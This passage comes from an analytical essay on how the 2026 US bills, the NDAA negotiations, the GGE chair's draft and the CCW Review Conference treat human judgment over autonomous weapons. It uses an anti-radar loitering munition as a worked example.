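Schiff's bill has the wording most favorable to a standing approval. It makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements" and requires that commander to exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control. Strikes on one type of radar during one month could be such a class.

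The bill's definition of the designated commander also suggests that its drafters did not intend to require a fresh judgment on each mission. The term means the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. An officer that senior is more likely to approve a campaign than to study the 20 square kilometers that one munition will search.

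The bill requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a designated period and area and against a designated set of targets. If it can't, it must stop until people have evaluated the problem. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule. Neither sets a maximum period or area, so a month and a whole region could qualify. The bill also requires the designated commander to review the case before the weapon attacks a target outside its authorization or takes an action likely to cause civilian harm beyond what the law allows. The second condition could require a new judgment when families move into the area, but only if the weapon or someone supervising it detects them; otherwise, the anti-radar munition would continue its search.

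Beyer's bill requires human oversight, approval, or a human in the loop for any decision to use an autonomous weapon "for an intentionally lethal purpose." A human in the loop normally means a person who must act before each strike, but because the clause requires only one of the three, a commander who oversees the use of the weapon more loosely would also satisfy it. The rule also applies to the decision to use the weapon, which people make at activation or earlier. And a commander could argue that destroying a radar is not an intentionally lethal purpose, even though its crew may be inside.

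### Verifying each target

Another clause in Beyer's bill may be the strictest in any of the three. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator must verify "any target" with a secondary source or with data not generated exclusively by AI. Except for the exempt defensive systems, this clause covers every use of force with these weapons, not only intentionally lethal uses.

The bill's effect depends on what "target" means, the question Sari raises about Article 57. If the target is the particular radar that the munition finds at 09:40, a person has to verify it between then and the strike. On this reading, a munition without a link would be unlawful under US law for five years. If the target can be a type of radar, planners could verify it weeks earlier from an intelligence file. The first reading is more natural, because people ordinarily verify an object, and a munition cannot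 hit a type of radar. But the bill does not define "target", and the Pentagon would have a strong incentive to adopt the second reading.

The clause does not require the second source to be recent. A database entry that an analyst typed in ten years ago would count as data not generated by AI. The rule could catch a classifier's error, such as mistaking a truck for a rocket launcher, but it might not have helped at Minab, where the information about the school was out of date.

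The Kelly and Schiff texts would at least make such failures easier to investigate, because both require records of target selection data, the weapon's decision logic and what operators did. Investigators could use these records to establish when a person last made a decision about the mission, but they would need other records to find out how old that person's information was.

### Lost links, exemptions and waivers

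Under Schiff's bill, an unmanned weapon that loses communications may attack only what an authorized operator had already selected. The rule applies to individual targets, specific groups, and "general classes or specific types of targets".

Suppose jamming cuts the munition's link at 09:10 and a radar switches on at 09:40. On a strict reading, the munition may not strike because nobody had selected that individual radar. On a permissive reading, it may strike because an operator had selected that type of radar. The permissive reading gives the words about classes and types a purpose, since they would be redundant if every individual target needed prior selection. But it also weakens the safeguard, because a standing approval of the radar type would let the munition continue after it lost contact. The rule is also hard to apply to a munition that never had a link.

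Kelly's bill instead calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the weapon. This is difficult for a loitering munition, because jamming prevents manual control. Designers could add a second communications channel or rely on the bill's condition that the mechanism be "appropriate given system design".

All three bills make allowances for defensive weapons. Beyer's bill exempts missile defense and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. Kelly's bill states that it doesn't prohibit systems for intercepting threats if human supervision remains part of their operational design. Schiff's bill exempts certain defensive systems when there is too little time for "individual human authorization of each engagement" and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result. That wording seems to imply that a person would otherwise authorize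 each engagement, but no section of the bill clearly requires this.

Schiff also exempts mines from the bill's main requirements, as Directive 3000.09 does.

None of the three bills has a waiver like the directive's for urgent military need, but Schiff's is unclear about what happens to weapons already in service that fail its requirements. It requires the defense secretary to "immediately cease all use" of them, and also to send Congress a plan that includes any justification for "continued use" during repairs. A future secretary could treat the second provision as permission to keep using weapons despite the first.

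### Where the defense bill stands

The Senate committee approved its version of the authorization bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House version called for updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The House passed its bill on 22 July.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated text, based on both bills. The House text of the same date is titled *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released its own version, so agreement was not complete. The committee's June language on autonomous weapons is therefore a proposal, and will become law only if the text that both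 chambers pass and the president signs includes it.

The Senate committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. The office that would certify the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. If that cut goes through, legal limits that depend on careful testing may be less effective than they look on paper.

### Two readings of the GGE's draft

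Paragraph 12 of the GGE chair's draft of 5 June deals with human judgment and control, and paragraph 12A refers to an "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The draft also states that constant direct control is not implied.

Paragraph 12A can mean that a person must apply the law to the particular attack. Someone would then have to consider the radar that switches on at 09:40 and the people around it, and Sari's proposal to let a machine complete the assessment would not be allowed. The paragraph can also mean that a person must judge beforehand whether the planned use of the weapon would comply with the law. A careful judgment at 06:00 or 08:00 would satisfy this reading. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept it, and so could the ICRC, although they disagree about how late the judgment has to be and how much it must cover.

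The statement about constant direct control does not settle which reading is right. It means that operators have no duty to steer the weapon or watch it continuously, which is close to what Germany has argued. But a state that wants human approval of every attack could also accept the sentence, because an operator who approves one strike at 09:40 is not exercising constant control. The ambiguity probably makes agreement easier, since states with different views can support the same words.

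On either reading, a standing approval alone does not fit the wording well, because the legal obligations include proportionality, which nobody can assess before someone has chosen the search area. A state could claim that a general assessment by its lawyers was enough, but the wording does not easily support that claim.

The GGE's chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). The words quoted above come from the chair's June draft, which did not commit any state.

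### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" ended in 2026. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November, was to decide the next step. Many states wanted it to open treaty negotiations. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

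The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome a minimal consensus.

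Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count partway through the conference, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL governs these weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the opponents could block a treaty mandate even though a majority wanted one.

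The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. Thöni's view has some merit, because elaborating an instrument is a more advanced task than formulating elements of one. But the drafting group still includes the states that opposed a treaty, and they can insist on wording as open as that of paragraph 12A.

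Supporting a treaty also does not mean agreeing about timing. A state may want binding rules mainly to ban weapons that target people, but have no settled view on whether a commander may approve an anti-radar mission at 06:00.

### What drafts show about existing law

These texts do not reliably show whether the law already requires human judgment during a mission. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, but a legislator may propose a rule for other reasons, such as distrust of a new technology, fear of accidents or pressure from voters.

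Several details suggest that the American bills go beyond what their sponsors think the law of war requires. Beyer's verification rule lasts for five years, but the IHL duty to verify targets is permanent, so the rule looks like a temporary safeguard while the Pentagon learns how far it can trust AI. Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility lists the ability to supervise separately from compliance with the law of armed conflict, which would be odd if compliance already included that ability. Schiff's exemptions for mines and some defensive systems also suggest this, because Congress can exempt a weapon from its own rules but not from IHL.

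The bills are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion too. Schiff's reference to a "class of engagements" identifies who will answer for what happens, but does not establish that one judgment about a class satisfies the rule of proportionality. An unpassed bill also represents the view of its sponsors, not of the United States. If Congress enacted the committee's text, it would be stronger evidence of American practice, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still leave the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

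The debate in Geneva is just as hard to interpret. Governments that say existing law was not designed for automated targeting might be conceding that it contains no rule on when a person must exercise judgment. They might equally believe, like the ICRC, that the law already requires human judgment and that a treaty would clarify the requirement and add limits. Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient doesn't show how Russia interprets that law. A government can also oppose a treaty just to keep its military options open.

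Military manuals are better evidence on this point, because states write them to explain what the law requires of their own forces. The Danish and Norwegian rules on rechecking listed targets are a stronger argument against relying on a month-old standing approval than anything in the 2026 drafts.
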